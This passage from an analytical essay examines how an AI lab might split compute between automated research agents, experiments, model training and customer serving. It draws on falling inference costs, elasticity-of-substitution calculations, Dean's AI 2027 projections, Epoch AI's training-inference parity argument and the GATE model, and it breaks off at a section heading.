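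Much of the remaining variation comes from how many chips each agent controls and how well it uses them. Agents accounted for at least half the cost when they had one GPU, but much less when they had several. The agent with the lowest share wasted most of its GPU time, so its low share doesn't indicate efficiency. None of these shares can be assumed to hold at a frontier lab, where a single experiment may use thousands of chips.

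### What tasks on a single GPU can show

Small tasks are useful for comparing researchers because many researchers can work on the same problem with the same resources. Such tasks can also produce ideas that are useful for other work. METR notes that Muon, an optimizer invented for the NanoGPT contest, has since become widely used.

But experiments that use little compute distort the comparison between thinking and experimenting in two ways. They make thinking look compute-intensive by comparison, as the break-even calculation showed. They also make research easier, because an agent that has a bad idea finds out quickly and loses little. Scoring a TasteVal solution usually takes less than ten minutes, whereas METR points out that a lab may not know how some pre-training changes affect a frontier model until it has spent millions of dollars on training. An agent that can rarely test its ideas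 has to rely more on its judgement, but it gets fewer results to help it improve that judgement.

Jaffe and Sherburn tried to make four of their tasks more realistic by hiding the scoring method, so that the Researcher had to find its own way to measure progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop isn't statistically significant. The experts never attempted the harder version, so they might have done worse on it too.

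The tasks also provide little evidence about original research. None of the 540 final model solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. Neither did the human experts' solutions, most of which combined known methods. Forty hours on one GPU may be too little for anyone to invent something, or known methods may be enough to do well. TasteVal also gives researchers the problem to solve, so it doesn't test how well they decide which problems deserve a lab's compute, which is a large part of the job.

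These limits matter for forecasts that use the results. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that better models speed up research only by doing more work per unit of inference. Jaffe and Sherburn add that better models also get more out of experiments. On TasteVal, the multiplier doubles with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so each point makes experiment compute go about 15% further. In a lab where AI directed all the research and no money went to people, this would make progress self-sustaining if γ, the return to better researchers, were above about 0.21. Most of γ's estimated range of 0.15 to 0.3 is above that threshold. The result would hold for almost any split between agents and experiments.

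But if people still account for a third of research spending, progress is self-sustaining only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of the spending. Both calculations assume that the multiplier rises as fast in frontier research as it does on tasks that fit on one H100, which nobody has yet tested.

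## Revising the split when inference gets cheaper

The splits worked out so far are based on a fixed amount of compute per unit of agent work, but that amount changes quickly as chips, models and the software that runs them improve. Suppose a lab gives agents 20% of its research compute, then finds a way to get ten times as much work from each chip-hour of inference. It could run the same agents on 2% of its research compute and give the rest to experiments. Or it could run far more agents, since each chip-hour spent on them now produces more work. The right choice depends on how well extra agent work can substitute for experiments.

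### How the best split responds

Economists often describe this kind of choice with a constant-elasticity function, which has both the fixed proportions and the power function used earlier as special cases:

R = [a × (e<sub>K</sub>K)<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − a) × (e<sub>E</sub>E)<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>

K and E are again the chip-hours for researchers and experiments, and R is research output, scaled so that doubling both inputs doubles it. Agents do e<sub>K</sub> units of research work per chip-hour of inference, the lab completes e<sub>E</sub> experiments per chip-hour, and a is the weight of agent work. The exponent ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. It measures how readily one input replaces the other when the relative chip-hours they require change. At σ = 0 the lab needs the two in fixed proportions, and at σ = 1 the formula becomes a power function.

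At the best split, one more chip-hour adds as much output in either use:

a × e<sub>K</sub><sup>ρ</sup> × K<sup>ρ−1</sup> = (1 − a) × e<sub>E</sub><sup>ρ</sup> × E<sup>ρ−1</sup>

Since 1 − ρ equals 1/σ, collecting K and E on one side and raising everything to the power σ gives

K/E = (a/(1 − a))<sup>σ</sup> × (e<sub>K</sub>/e<sub>E</sub>)<sup>σ−1</sup>

Cheaper inference raises e<sub>K</sub> but does not change the first factor, so its effect on the agents' share of compute depends on the exponent σ − 1. The share rises if σ is above 1, falls if σ is below 1, and stays the same if σ is exactly 1.

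A 20% share means K/E is 0.25, and a tenfold gain in e<sub>K</sub> multiplies that ratio by 10<sup>σ−1</sup>. The table shows the new best split and how much the lab gets from it compared with before the gain.

| σ | Agents' share | Agent work | Experiments | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1.2× | 1.2× | 1.2× |
| 0.5 | 7% | 3.7× | 1.2× | 1.3× |
| 1 | 20% | 10× | 1× | 1.6× |
| 2 | 71% | 36× | 0.36× | 2.8× |

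At σ = 0.5, the lab moves almost two-thirds of the agents' chips to experiments, and the agents still do 3.7 times as much work as before. At σ = 2, the lab gives up most of its experiments and relies on agents to work out what those experiments would have shown.

Even if inference took no compute, a lab that needs agent work and experiments in fixed proportions would gain little. If agents use 20 of every 100 chips, the lab could move those 20 to experiments, which would then run on 100 chips instead of 80. Output would rise to 1.25 times its original level and no further, because more agent work adds nothing without more experiments. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, the limit is about 1.56 times. There is no limit when σ is 1 or above, although at σ = 1 each further tenfold gain in inference efficiency raises output by only 58%.

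Nobody knows what σ is in a frontier lab. The two models that Whitfill and Wu fitted to data on labour and compute gave opposite answers, and the value could change as agents get better at predicting results. A wrong guess can lower output or forfeit much of the possible gain. If the lab raises agents to 71% of its compute and σ turns out to be 0.5, output falls to 45% of its level before inference got cheaper. If it cuts them to 7% and σ is 2, output rises to 1.5 times that level, when it could have reached 2.8 times. Leaving the split at 20% gives 1.2 times at σ = 0.5 and about 2.1 times at σ = 2. A lab that doesn't know σ therefore has good reason to move its chips gradually.

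### What a falling share means

In the example, the agents' share of compute falls from 20% to 7% because a shortage of experiments now limits research. The agents do almost four times as much work as before, so their smaller share doesn't mean they have become less useful to the lab.

After the tenfold gain but before the lab moves any chips, its agents produce ten times as many plans and analyses for the same number of experiments. Experiments are now the bottleneck, and at σ = 0.5 an additional chip-hour adds ten times as much output when spent on an experiment as when spent running an agent. The lab therefore moves chips to experiments until an additional chip-hour adds the same output in either use.

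Experiments still limit progress after the move, now in the sense that making them more efficient raises output far more than making inference more efficient does. With agents on 7% of the compute, making inference another 1% more efficient raises output by about 0.07%, while making experiments 1% more efficient raises it by 0.93%. The next improvement in serving software will do much less for research than the last one did.

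The share may also fall because the lab has started testing its ideas on larger models, or because its agents have performed worse than expected. An outsider could use the quantity of agent work to tell these causes apart. In the example, that quantity grows even as the share falls.

### How fast inference is getting cheaper

A tenfold gain is a convenient example. Published estimates of how long such a gain takes range from a few months to several years, mostly because they measure different things.

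Token prices have fallen fastest. Epoch AI measured how quickly the price per token fell for models that reached a given score on one of six benchmarks. For models matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, the price fell 40-fold a year. For other milestones, the decline ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. Epoch AI cautioned that the steepest declines were all recent and might not last.

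The price of a token is a poor guide to the cost of a task if newer models use more tokens. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) therefore multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by their price at the time. They found that the cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Their evidence is weakest on the benchmark most relevant to research agents, SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software. There they had only 13 data points for the most cost-effective models. The central estimate is a 4.7-fold fall per year, but the 90% interval runs from a rise of nearly 50% to a 32-fold fall.

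*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) gives a newer, faster estimate. It finds that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, based on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) illustrates this with OpenAI's o3, which in January 2025 could score 75% on PhD-level science questions for 30 cents each. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for $0.0004 a question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives this as a fall of roughly 725-fold, which is about 80-fold a year and far above the 13-fold average.

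The 13-fold rate is also less steady than it sounds. Roodman and Bye apply it to the past five years, but Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that the data start in 2023 and the earlier years are extrapolated. According to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor*, costs on the five benchmarks fell 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later. Those rates equal annual declines of 75-fold and less than fivefold. On some tasks, costs didn't change for a long time and then dropped suddenly.

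Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline by tracking all text and code models with prices and benchmark scores, not just the cheapest ones that reach a target. Adjusted for capability, posted prices per token fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The adjusted prices didn't fall at all during the first seven months of 2026. The estimated decline depends on which benchmarks define capability, and it is slower without six benchmarks that show signs of having leaked into training data.

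Zhu found no clear decline in the price of a completed task, but the data are too limited to rule one out. The token counts all come from one round of measurements in July or August 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month, and they cover only 14 of the 87 models on Roodman's cost frontier.

| Estimate | What it follows | Annual fall | Time to a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Token price at a fixed score | 9× to 900× | 4 to 13 months |
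| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a fixed score | 13× | 11 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a benchmark run at a fixed score | 5× to 10× | 12 to 17 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, algorithms only | The same, without cheaper chips or competition | 3× | 25 months |
| Zhu | Token prices across the market, adjusted for capability | 1.7× | 4.5 years |

The fourth row is probably the most relevant for a lab that runs its own agents. Market prices fall partly because sellers accept smaller margins, which doesn't free up any chips. Gundlach and colleagues exclude this effect by looking only at open-weight models, which anyone can run, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the hardware. They also remove the effect of cheaper chips, which mostly benefits experiments as well and so has little effect on e<sub>K</sub>/e<sub>E</sub>. The remaining fall is about threefold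 a year, which they attribute to better algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data and smaller models trained to imitate larger ones.

At that rate, a lab with σ = 0.5 would need to cut its agents' share of compute from 20% to 7% over about two years. But the estimate of that rate comes from science and mathematics questions, and nobody has measured how quickly a fixed amount of research is getting cheaper.

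### Why the bill can still grow

A lab's bill for agents would fall with the cost of a token if nothing else changed, but labs have moved to stronger models, run more agents and let each agent use more tokens.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best-scoring model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, while any fixed score was getting much cheaper to reach. In their example of how both can happen, inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next small improvement needs 100 times as much of it, so the best available result costs ten times more.

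Similarly, in Zhu's price data, new models usually launch at about the same price as the models they surpass, and the average posted price rose about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. The adjusted index fell only because models got better. A lab that always moves its agents to the newest model therefore gets better work per token, but its bill doesn't shrink.

Stronger models also take on longer tasks. In a reply to Ord, Epoch AI agrees with him that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. Harder tasks often need more steps whatever the model, so an agent that moves from fixing a bug to running a week-long study will use more tokens even if it wastes none. Labs can at least choose which tasks get more tokens. Ord notes that a developer might use 1,000 times more inference on a hard mathematics problem than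 on a simple one, whereas a larger model uses more compute on every task.

Labs then add more agents. OpenAI's median spending per researcher rose 16-fold between June and October 2026, while PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic cut or froze their token prices within six weeks that summer.

e<sub>K</sub> can rise even as the bill grows. If a new model costs ten times as much per task but does 20 times as much useful research, e<sub>K</sub> has doubled. Redwood Research tested whether models still improve when their cost is limited. It estimated the longest task that models have a more than 50% chance of completing for less than a set fraction of what a person would charge. With limits from 1/4 down to 1/32 of the human cost, that length still doubled about every three months, so models have not become more capable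 merely by using more inference.

Spending on agents can also grow while their share of compute shrinks. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is about three times that of 2025. If a lab's research compute tripled while inference became ten times more productive, and σ were 0.5, agents would drop from 20% of the compute to 7% but use 10% more chips. So we can't conclude from the rise in spending per researcher alone that agents are displacing experiments.

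The 100-fold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding inference is harder to reconcile with a σ below 1, because in the formula cheaper inference would then have reduced the share. Cheaper tokens can't explain such a rise even if σ is high. Half a year at Roodman's rate makes inference 3.6 times cheaper, and σ would have to be about 4.6 for that price drop to produce a 100-fold increase.

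A more likely explanation is that agents became able to do work that only people could do before. An index of the cost of a fixed score doesn't capture this, because older models couldn't have done the work with any amount of inference. The two-input formula leaves out human researchers, so it can't distinguish agents that replace experiments from agents that replace people. Agents could keep gaining compute as long as there are human tasks left to take over. Once they had taken over most of those tasks, further savings on inference would leave the lab with the choice in the table, and the agents' share would start to fall if σ is below 1.

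### When experiments get cheaper too

The split depends on the ratio e<sub>K</sub>/e<sub>E</sub>, and so far only e<sub>K</sub> has improved. If inference and experiments both become ten times cheaper, the agents' share stays at 20% for every value of σ. Research output would rise tenfold, even in the fixed-proportions lab, which could gain at most 25% from free inference alone.

There is some reason to expect the two to improve together. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of the annual fall in the compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability. The most widely used estimate is threefold for pre-training, and estimates for the whole training process are 3.5-fold and tenfold. The threefold and 3.5-fold estimates are close to the threefold annual improvement in inference that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithms. If the compute needed for experiments falls at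 the same rate as the compute needed for training, e<sub>K</sub>/e<sub>E</sub> hardly changes, and a forecast could reasonably hold the agents' share constant, as with Dean's 6%.

The compute needed for experiments may not fall at that rate, though. To test whether an idea works at a given model size, a lab has to train a model of that size, and better algorithms reduce the compute needed only if a smaller or shorter run produces the same result. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have improved more slowly at small scale, by about 1.5-fold a year compared with 2.5-fold at the frontier. Since most experiments are small, they may have benefited less than final training runs.

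Experiments could even come to need more compute. Cunningham and colleagues say it is unclear whether the need for experiment compute grows with the size of training runs, which have used four to five times more compute each year since 2010. If each of a lab's experiments needed 4.5 times more compute after a year, while its agents became three times more efficient, e<sub>K</sub>/e<sub>E</sub> would rise 13.5-fold. At σ = 0.5, the agents' share of compute would fall from 20% to about 6%. Experiments would take nearly all the rest, but the lab would still complete far fewer of them unless its compute budget grew.

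The best split also depends on how much of an experiment's compute goes to inference. Reinforcement learning trials and evaluations use a lot of inference. Ord cites reports that xAI used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training when it developed Grok 4, and that OpenAI may have used many runs of o1 to generate training data for o3. Experiments that test such methods get cheaper when inference does.

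Suppose again that inference becomes ten times more productive, and that the training part of each experiment costs as much as before. If half of an experiment's compute is inference, the whole experiment now needs 55% of the compute it used to need, so e<sub>E</sub> rises 1.8 times. The agents' best share then changes less than in the first table:

| Share of experiment compute that is inference | Agents' share at σ = 0.5 | Agents' share at σ = 2 |
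|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 71% |
| 50% | 10% | 58% |
| 90% | 15% | 32% |
| All | 20% | 20% |

When experiments consist mostly of inference, misestimating σ does a lab much less harm, because the best split stays fairly close to 20% as σ varies.

Some savings on agents don't carry over to these experiments. Faster serving software helps both, but a lab may also cut its bill by moving routine agent work to a small model that imitates a large one. That doesn't make a reinforcement learning trial on the large model any cheaper, because the large model still has to write its own attempts. Gundlach and colleagues expect the rising cost of running frontier models to make such trials slower and more expensive, since each needs large volumes of output on increasingly complex tasks. A lab could then have cheap agents waiting for costly trials, even though both run on inference.

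### Chips that can only run researchers

These calculations all assume that the lab can move any chip from one use to the other. A lab that buys inference-only chips may get cheaper agent work but no more capacity for training experiments.

The first inference-only chips a lab buys are nearly as good as general ones. Suppose the lab has 100 general chips, with agents on 20 and experiments on 80, and adds inference-only chips that can do as much agent work as 25 general chips. It moves all its agents onto the new chips and uses all 100 general chips for experiments. Agent work and experiments both grow by 25%, so output does too, whatever σ is. The lab would get the same increase from 25 more general chips.

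Beyond that point, the lab has no more general chips to free for experiments. If it buys enough inference-only chips to do the agent work of 100 general ones, it has five times as much agent work as at the start but only 1.25 times as many experiments. Output rises to about 1.5 times the original level at σ = 0.5 and 1.8 times at σ = 2, whereas buying 100 more general chips would double it. If σ is low, the inference-only chips would have to be much cheaper to make up for this difference. In a lab that needs agent work and experiments in fixed proportions, any inference-only chips beyond the equivalent of 25 general ones would be useless for research.

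Agents in this lab occupy half of the total capacity. At σ = 0.5, one more general chip would add 16 times as much output as one more inference-only chip. The lab can't act on that difference until it buys different hardware, unless its experiments include enough rollouts and evaluations to use the inference chips. The agents' half share could be mistaken for a sign that the lab has found σ to be high.

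## Fitting research alongside product serving and frontier training

The calculations so far divide a fixed amount of research compute between agents and experiments. But a lab also chooses that amount, because the same chips could serve customers or train the next model. A lab can serve fewer customers or train a smaller model to run more agents without cutting experiments.

### What each use returns

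Product serving brings in money, which the lab can spend on more chips. In an extreme case described in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the company was reportedly about to double its quarterly compute spending from around $3 billion to $6 billion. Fast revenue growth also attracts investors, so an extra dollar of revenue can increase chip spending by more than a dollar.

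A final training run produces a better model, which the lab can both sell and use as a researcher. The lab can run any number of copies of that model without training again, so a final run is worth more to a lab that does a lot of inference. The lab also has to decide when to stop training. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, probably because OpenAI was under pressure to release it and did not want to take longer to scale up its post-training. GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included.

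Inference by the automated researchers produces the ideas, code and analysis that go into experiments. Experiments produce better methods, which can reduce the compute needed for later training runs, experiments and inference. Neither earns revenue until the lab uses the results in a model or in its serving software.

To compare serving with research, we can convert revenue into later compute. Suppose a chip-hour of serving earns r dollars after other costs, and a chip-hour next year will cost c dollars. Serving then buys r/c chip-hours of research next year for each one the lab gives up now. If v<sub>0</sub> is the value of a chip-hour of research now and v<sub>1</sub> its value next year, serving is the better use when

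r / c > v<sub>0</sub> / v<sub>1</sub>

A lab in a close race, or one that expects its discoveries to speed up its later research, will have a high v<sub>0</sub> and should serve fewer customers. A lab with very profitable customers should serve more of them.

The rule assumes that money can buy chips. OpenAI and Anthropic can now outbid other users because together they had only about 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI considers a case where two labs start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world's total triples. Within five years they would have about 80% of it. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as chip production, and extra revenue would mostly raise the price of chips, so serving would do less for future research than it does now.

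### The division in AI 2027

Dean projects how a leading lab modeled on OpenAI will divide its compute. The last two columns multiply his percentages by his estimates of the lab's total compute, which are 250,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 15 million in late 2027.

| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Late 2027 | H100-equivalents, 2024 | H100-equivalents, late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% | 100,000 | 3.0 million |
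| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 22% | 50,000 | 3.3 million |
| Experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% | 10,000 | 5.3 million |
| Researcher inference | 1% | 4% | 6% | 2,500 | 0.9 million |
| Product serving | 33% | 28% | 13% | 82,500 | 2.0 million |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 4% | 5,000 | 0.6 million |

In this projection, running the AI researchers takes almost no compute away from experiments. Between 2024 and late 2027, experiments' share of the lab's compute rises by 31 percentage points and the researchers' share rises by five, while the shares for training runs and serving each fall by 20. Compute for serving customers still grows 24-fold, because the lab's total grows 60-fold.

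Dean expects training to lose its share because the lab does no large pre-training runs in 2027 and instead improves a model it pre-trained in 2026. Most of its new chips go to research. Serving loses its share because the lab delays releasing its best models, which are more useful for its own research. These conditions are part of the AI 2027 scenario, and the late 2027 column describes the version in which the lab is racing its rivals.

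He gives researchers only 6% because he expects experiments, not research labour, to be scarce. That is a good reason for a low share, but not for 6% in particular. Under the power function used earlier, the best split of the 41% shared by researchers and experiments would give researchers about 10%, though the change would make little difference to the lab.

Dean calls this part of his forecast "a best guess not an informed forecast", whereas he describes his projections of chip production as uncertain but informed. The monitoring row also lists 4% for late 2027, but his stated method, adding the shares for serving and researchers and dividing by 20, gives 1%.

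Kumar and Manning (2025) built on these guesses in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, which predicts how many models will exceed the compute thresholds in AI regulations. They took training shares of 40% for 2025 and 2026 and 30% for 2027 from Dean, but kept 30% for 2028 because they thought Dean's 20% assumed very aggressive automation.

### Why the 2024 column differs from Epoch AI's estimate

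The 2024 column of Dean's table gives training runs ten times as much compute as experiments, which seems to contradict Epoch AI's finding that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute. But the two sources agree fairly well on the split between R&D and serving customers. R&D accounts for 65% of compute in Dean's table and about 71% of spending in Epoch AI's estimate.

Much of the contradiction comes from differing definitions. Epoch AI counts only the runs that produced released models, while Dean's 40% covers all large training work, including attempts to scale up to the next generation.

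Dean mentions two training workloads for 2024, a pre-training run on 100,000 H100s for four months and reinforcement learning on an average of 100,000 H100s for two and a half months. Spread over the year, they average about 54,000 H100s, or 22% of the total, so the other 18 of his 40 percentage points aren't tied to a particular run. If that remainder consisted of trials and abandoned attempts, Epoch AI would classify it with the experiments.

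By Epoch AI's definition, Dean's account would put final runs at about a third of R&D compute, still more than three times Epoch AI's estimate. Reinforcement learning may explain part of the disagreement. OpenAI was developing its first reasoning models that year, and a lot of this work was probably experimental. Without the reinforcement learning, the share falls to about 20%, which is close to Epoch AI's highest assumptions for GPT-4.5.

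The definition of experiment compute also affects how large researcher inference looks beside experiments. Dean's 2026 column gives researchers 4% and experiments 6%, so researchers use 40% of the combined compute. Their share falls to 13% if synthetic data counts as experiment compute. In late 2027, researchers' share is 15% under the narrow definition and just under 10% with synthetic data included. Dean's narrow definition therefore makes agents' compute use look comparable to that of experiments in 2026, although his labs would be using far more compute for other trial work.

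### Checking the projection for 2026

Dean's forecast that the leading lab would use an average of 4 million H100-equivalents in total during 2026 still looks about right. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's total at about 1.7 million at the end of 2025 and cites outside forecasts that imply roughly fourfold growth in 2026. If that growth is steady, the average for the year will be about 3.7 million.

The chips cost more than he expected. His usage table puts compute spending in 2026 at $30 billion, and his separate financial projection puts it at $40 billion. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion. Higher rents probably explain part of the difference, since Epoch AI reports that GPU-hour prices had risen by around 30% by May.

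Dean's forecast of the split between R&D and customers looks less accurate. Dean expected R&D to take 68% of compute in 2025 and 70% in 2026. OpenAI's R&D share in 2025 was only about half, or 56% if we use the projection of about $9 billion that Epoch AI cites, and customers were taking more of its compute. Anthropic fits Dean's forecast better, because research and training still took the majority of its compute spending in 2025.

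A 4% share for researcher inference in 2026 is plausible. The earlier estimates from OpenAI's spending per researcher, which assume a lognormal distribution, put agents at 6% to 17% of R&D compute in August. If R&D gets half the chips, that is 3% to 8.5% of the total. By October, agents could have been using 20% of R&D compute, or 10% of the total, which is more than Dean allows them at any time in 2027. These estimates are too rough to show that he was wrong, but 6% no longer looks like a natural ceiling.

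Nothing comparable is known about OpenAI's experiments in 2026. The jump from 6% to 35% is the largest change in Dean's table, and most of it falls in 2027, so it remains untested.

### Should training and inference cost the same?

Epoch AI's argument for spending about equally on training and inference starts from the observation that training a model happened to take roughly as much compute as a year of serving at OpenAI. Altman had said that OpenAI generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. A model of that period trained on around 10 trillion tokens, and training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating one. Training one model therefore took about as much compute as generating 30 trillion tokens.

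Epoch AI thinks this happens because a lab can often get the same quality of answer in two ways. It can train a smaller model for longer, or train less and let the model generate more when it is used. As a rough rule, ten times as much training compute cuts inference compute by 90%.

Suppose a lab uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. It could increase training to 10 units and cut inference to 10 without its users noticing a difference, which would reduce the total from 101 units to 20. Shifting the balance from there in either direction would raise the total, so an equal split uses the least compute.

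The exchange rate may not be one to one. Let β be the number of tenfold increases in training that save α tenfold reductions in inference. Starting from training compute T and inference compute I, a lab that moves a distance t along this trade-off uses

T × 10<sup>βt</sup> + I × 10<sup>−αt</sup>

If T and I are already the best choice, the derivative of the total at t = 0 is zero. This gives βT = αI, so training's share of compute is α/(α + β). For example, if ten times the training compute cuts inference compute by 99%, β is 1 and α is 2, and a lab with 300 units should use 200 for training and 100 for inference.

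Epoch AI lists several techniques for making this trade and how far each can go. If we assume a constant exchange rate over the whole range, we can calculate a training share for each technique.

| Technique | Largest change in training compute | Largest change in inference compute | Implied training share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 16× | 5× | 37% |
| Tree search in games | 40× | 40× | 50% |
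| Pruning (removing weights) | 10× | 10× | 50% |
| Many attempts, answers costly to check | 10× | 28× | 59% |
| Many attempts, answers cheap to check | 1,000× | 1,000,000× | 67% |

All the implied shares are between about a third and two-thirds. One use would need ten times as much compute as the other only if the exchange rate were ten to one, which is far from any rate in the table.

The argument fails if a lab has already gone as far as the techniques allow. For instance, its model might be as small as it can be without losing quality while demand keeps growing, so inference would continue to grow past training. A lab also has to guess future demand before it trains the model. Epoch AI notes in its study of these techniques that inference over a model's lifetime often takes much more compute than training did.

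OpenAI's 2024 spending is a weak test of parity between training and inference. Inference cost about $2 billion, four times the cost of the final training runs but less than half the cost of all R&D compute. Both ratios are within a factor of ten, so parity holds loosely in either case. Epoch AI's trade-off strictly concerns the training of the model that users run, which favours comparing inference with the final runs. But OpenAI's experiments also made inference cheaper, so some of their cost belongs on the training side.

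### What parity means for researcher inference

Customers and automated researchers can run the same model, so the researchers' inference counts towards the total that the lab should balance against training. Dean's projection comes close to this balance, although he doesn't give it as a reason for his numbers. In 2024, serving, researchers and monitoring together get 36% of the compute, and training runs get 40%. In late 2027, the shares are 23% and 20%.

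By this argument, a lab whose agents start to need a lot of compute could respond by putting more compute into training. Suppose training uses 10% of the lab's compute and inference for agents and customers uses 40%. At a one-to-one exchange rate, doubling training to 20% would halve inference to 20%. This would free 10% of the lab's compute for experiments, with the same work from its agents and the same service for its customers.

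This works only if the model runs long enough to save as much compute as the extra training used. A lab may replace its internal research model within months, and the saving stops when it does. Serving the same model to customers helps, because the saving then applies to many more tokens. A lab that keeps its best model to itself has less reason to do the extra training, unless its agents use a great deal of compute.

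Parity doesn't determine how a lab should divide compute between agents and experiments, because it relies on a trade-off between training a model better and letting it think longer to get the same answer. A better-trained model can reduce the thinking an agent needs, but the agent's proposed experiment still has to run. An equal split between agents and experiments would require thinking to replace experiments at the same rate, and the TasteVal results on longer thinking are too uncertain to establish that.

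We also have to separate, as Ord does, the inference used to serve a deployed model to outside users from the inference used for training within the lab. Rollouts and synthetic data are in the second group. If we moved Dean's synthetic data from training to inference, inference would have 45% of the compute in late 2027 and training would still have 20%.

### Why GATE gives training so much more

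*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) models the world economy as people invest in AI, AI takes over tasks, and the extra output pays for more AI. Kumar and Manning report that GATE allocates 90% of compute to training in 2024 and 70% in 2028. Dean puts the share for training runs at 40%, falling to 20% at the end of 2027.

In *GATE*, an imaginary planner runs the whole economy and tries to give people the highest consumption over many decades. Each year the planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware, hardware research and software research. The planner also divides the existing compute between just two uses:

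training compute + inference compute = total compute

All training compute adds to a single, growing training run, which determines which tasks AI can do. Inference compute determines how many AI workers do them, and extra inference can also let a model do somewhat harder tasks. On the default setting, 100 times more inference compute raises a model's capability as much as ten times more training compute.

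GATE's budget for software research is in dollars rather than chips, so the model has no separate compute for experiments, synthetic data or automated researchers. The budget starts at $5 billion a year, which assumes 50,000 researchers earning $100,000 each. In Dean's table, training runs, synthetic data and experiments together account for 64% of compute in 2024 and 77% in late 2027, which is not very far from GATE's levels.

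The trends still go in opposite directions. Dean's combined share rises because his lab shifts from serving customers to research. The planner's training share falls, presumably because running AI workers becomes more valuable as they can do more tasks. The main reason for the shift in Dean's scenario is the automation of AI research, which GATE leaves out.

In the basic version of GATE, the planner knows exactly what future training will achieve and can wait years for the benefits, which probably also helps explain the 90%. A real lab needs revenue and can't be sure that a larger model will find buyers. With GATE's default values, the world starts with about 10<sup>28</sup> operations a year for running AI, and the largest training run so far has used 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Putting 90% of a year's operations into one run would make that run about 180 times as large as any before it. By Dean's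 conversion, it would occupy about 900,000 H100-equivalents for a year, around half of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A company that did this would have far less compute left for customers and experiments.

Under the parity rule, GATE's default exchange rate would give training two-thirds of the compute, close to the 70% for 2028. This may be a coincidence, since the planner's allocation depends on much more than the compute needed for a fixed level of quality. In the model's documentation, Epoch AI describes the results as conditional, not as its own forecasts, and considers the numbers much less reliable than the general patterns. GATE is useful for thinking about why a society might invest in training before it runs many AI workers, but it gives a lab little help in deciding how many of its chips should run agents.

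### How companies describe their own choices

Companies say more publicly about their total compute than about how they divide it. Brockman's $50 billion figure covers everything OpenAI does. Anthropic describes its compute as one resource shared across all workloads, which implies that it can move chips between customers and research, but the description doesn't cover how it chooses between them.

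According to Epoch AI, Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, which serves Gemini models to businesses and rents chips to other companies, including Anthropic. The rest is shared between Google DeepMind and products such as recommender systems. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's research and the serving of its models together use slightly less than half of Google's total. DeepMind's experiments may therefore be competing for compute with Cloud customers, including rivals such as Anthropic.

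At Meta, research competes for compute with the systems that choose posts and advertisements. In mid-2025, according to outside estimates, the company split its compute about evenly between those systems and frontier AI. Later that year, while trying to hire top researchers, Mark Zuckerberg promised his new Superintelligence Labs "industry-leading levels of compute". Such a promise commits chips to research before anyone knows which experiments will need them, and Meta would find it awkward to break when advertising needs more compute.

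SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has gone furthest in the other direction. In 2026 it agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. The two sites together had about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the company gave up more than half of that capacity, while planning to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million. It traded research and serving capacity now for money that could buy more later, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying well above the usual price.

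A lab can also free chips for research without moving a whole data centre. It can limit how many requests each customer may send while keeping prices the same. The limits affect heavy users most, so the cost to the lab depends on how much those users pay and how easily they can switch to a competitor. A tighter limit shows outsiders that the lab has too few chips for its customers at the current price, but the cause might be a surge in demand rather than a shift of chips to research.

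Delaying a release has a similar effect. While only staff can use a model, the lab needs no chips to serve it to the public. Dean assumes that OpenAI's employees had early access to o1 and o3 in 2024, which took very little compute. In his 2027 scenario, the delay matters far more because the model does most of the research. The lab may also sell early access to a few large customers at high prices, which would let it keep much of the revenue while serving only a small part of the demand.

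### A lab that moves a tenth of its chips

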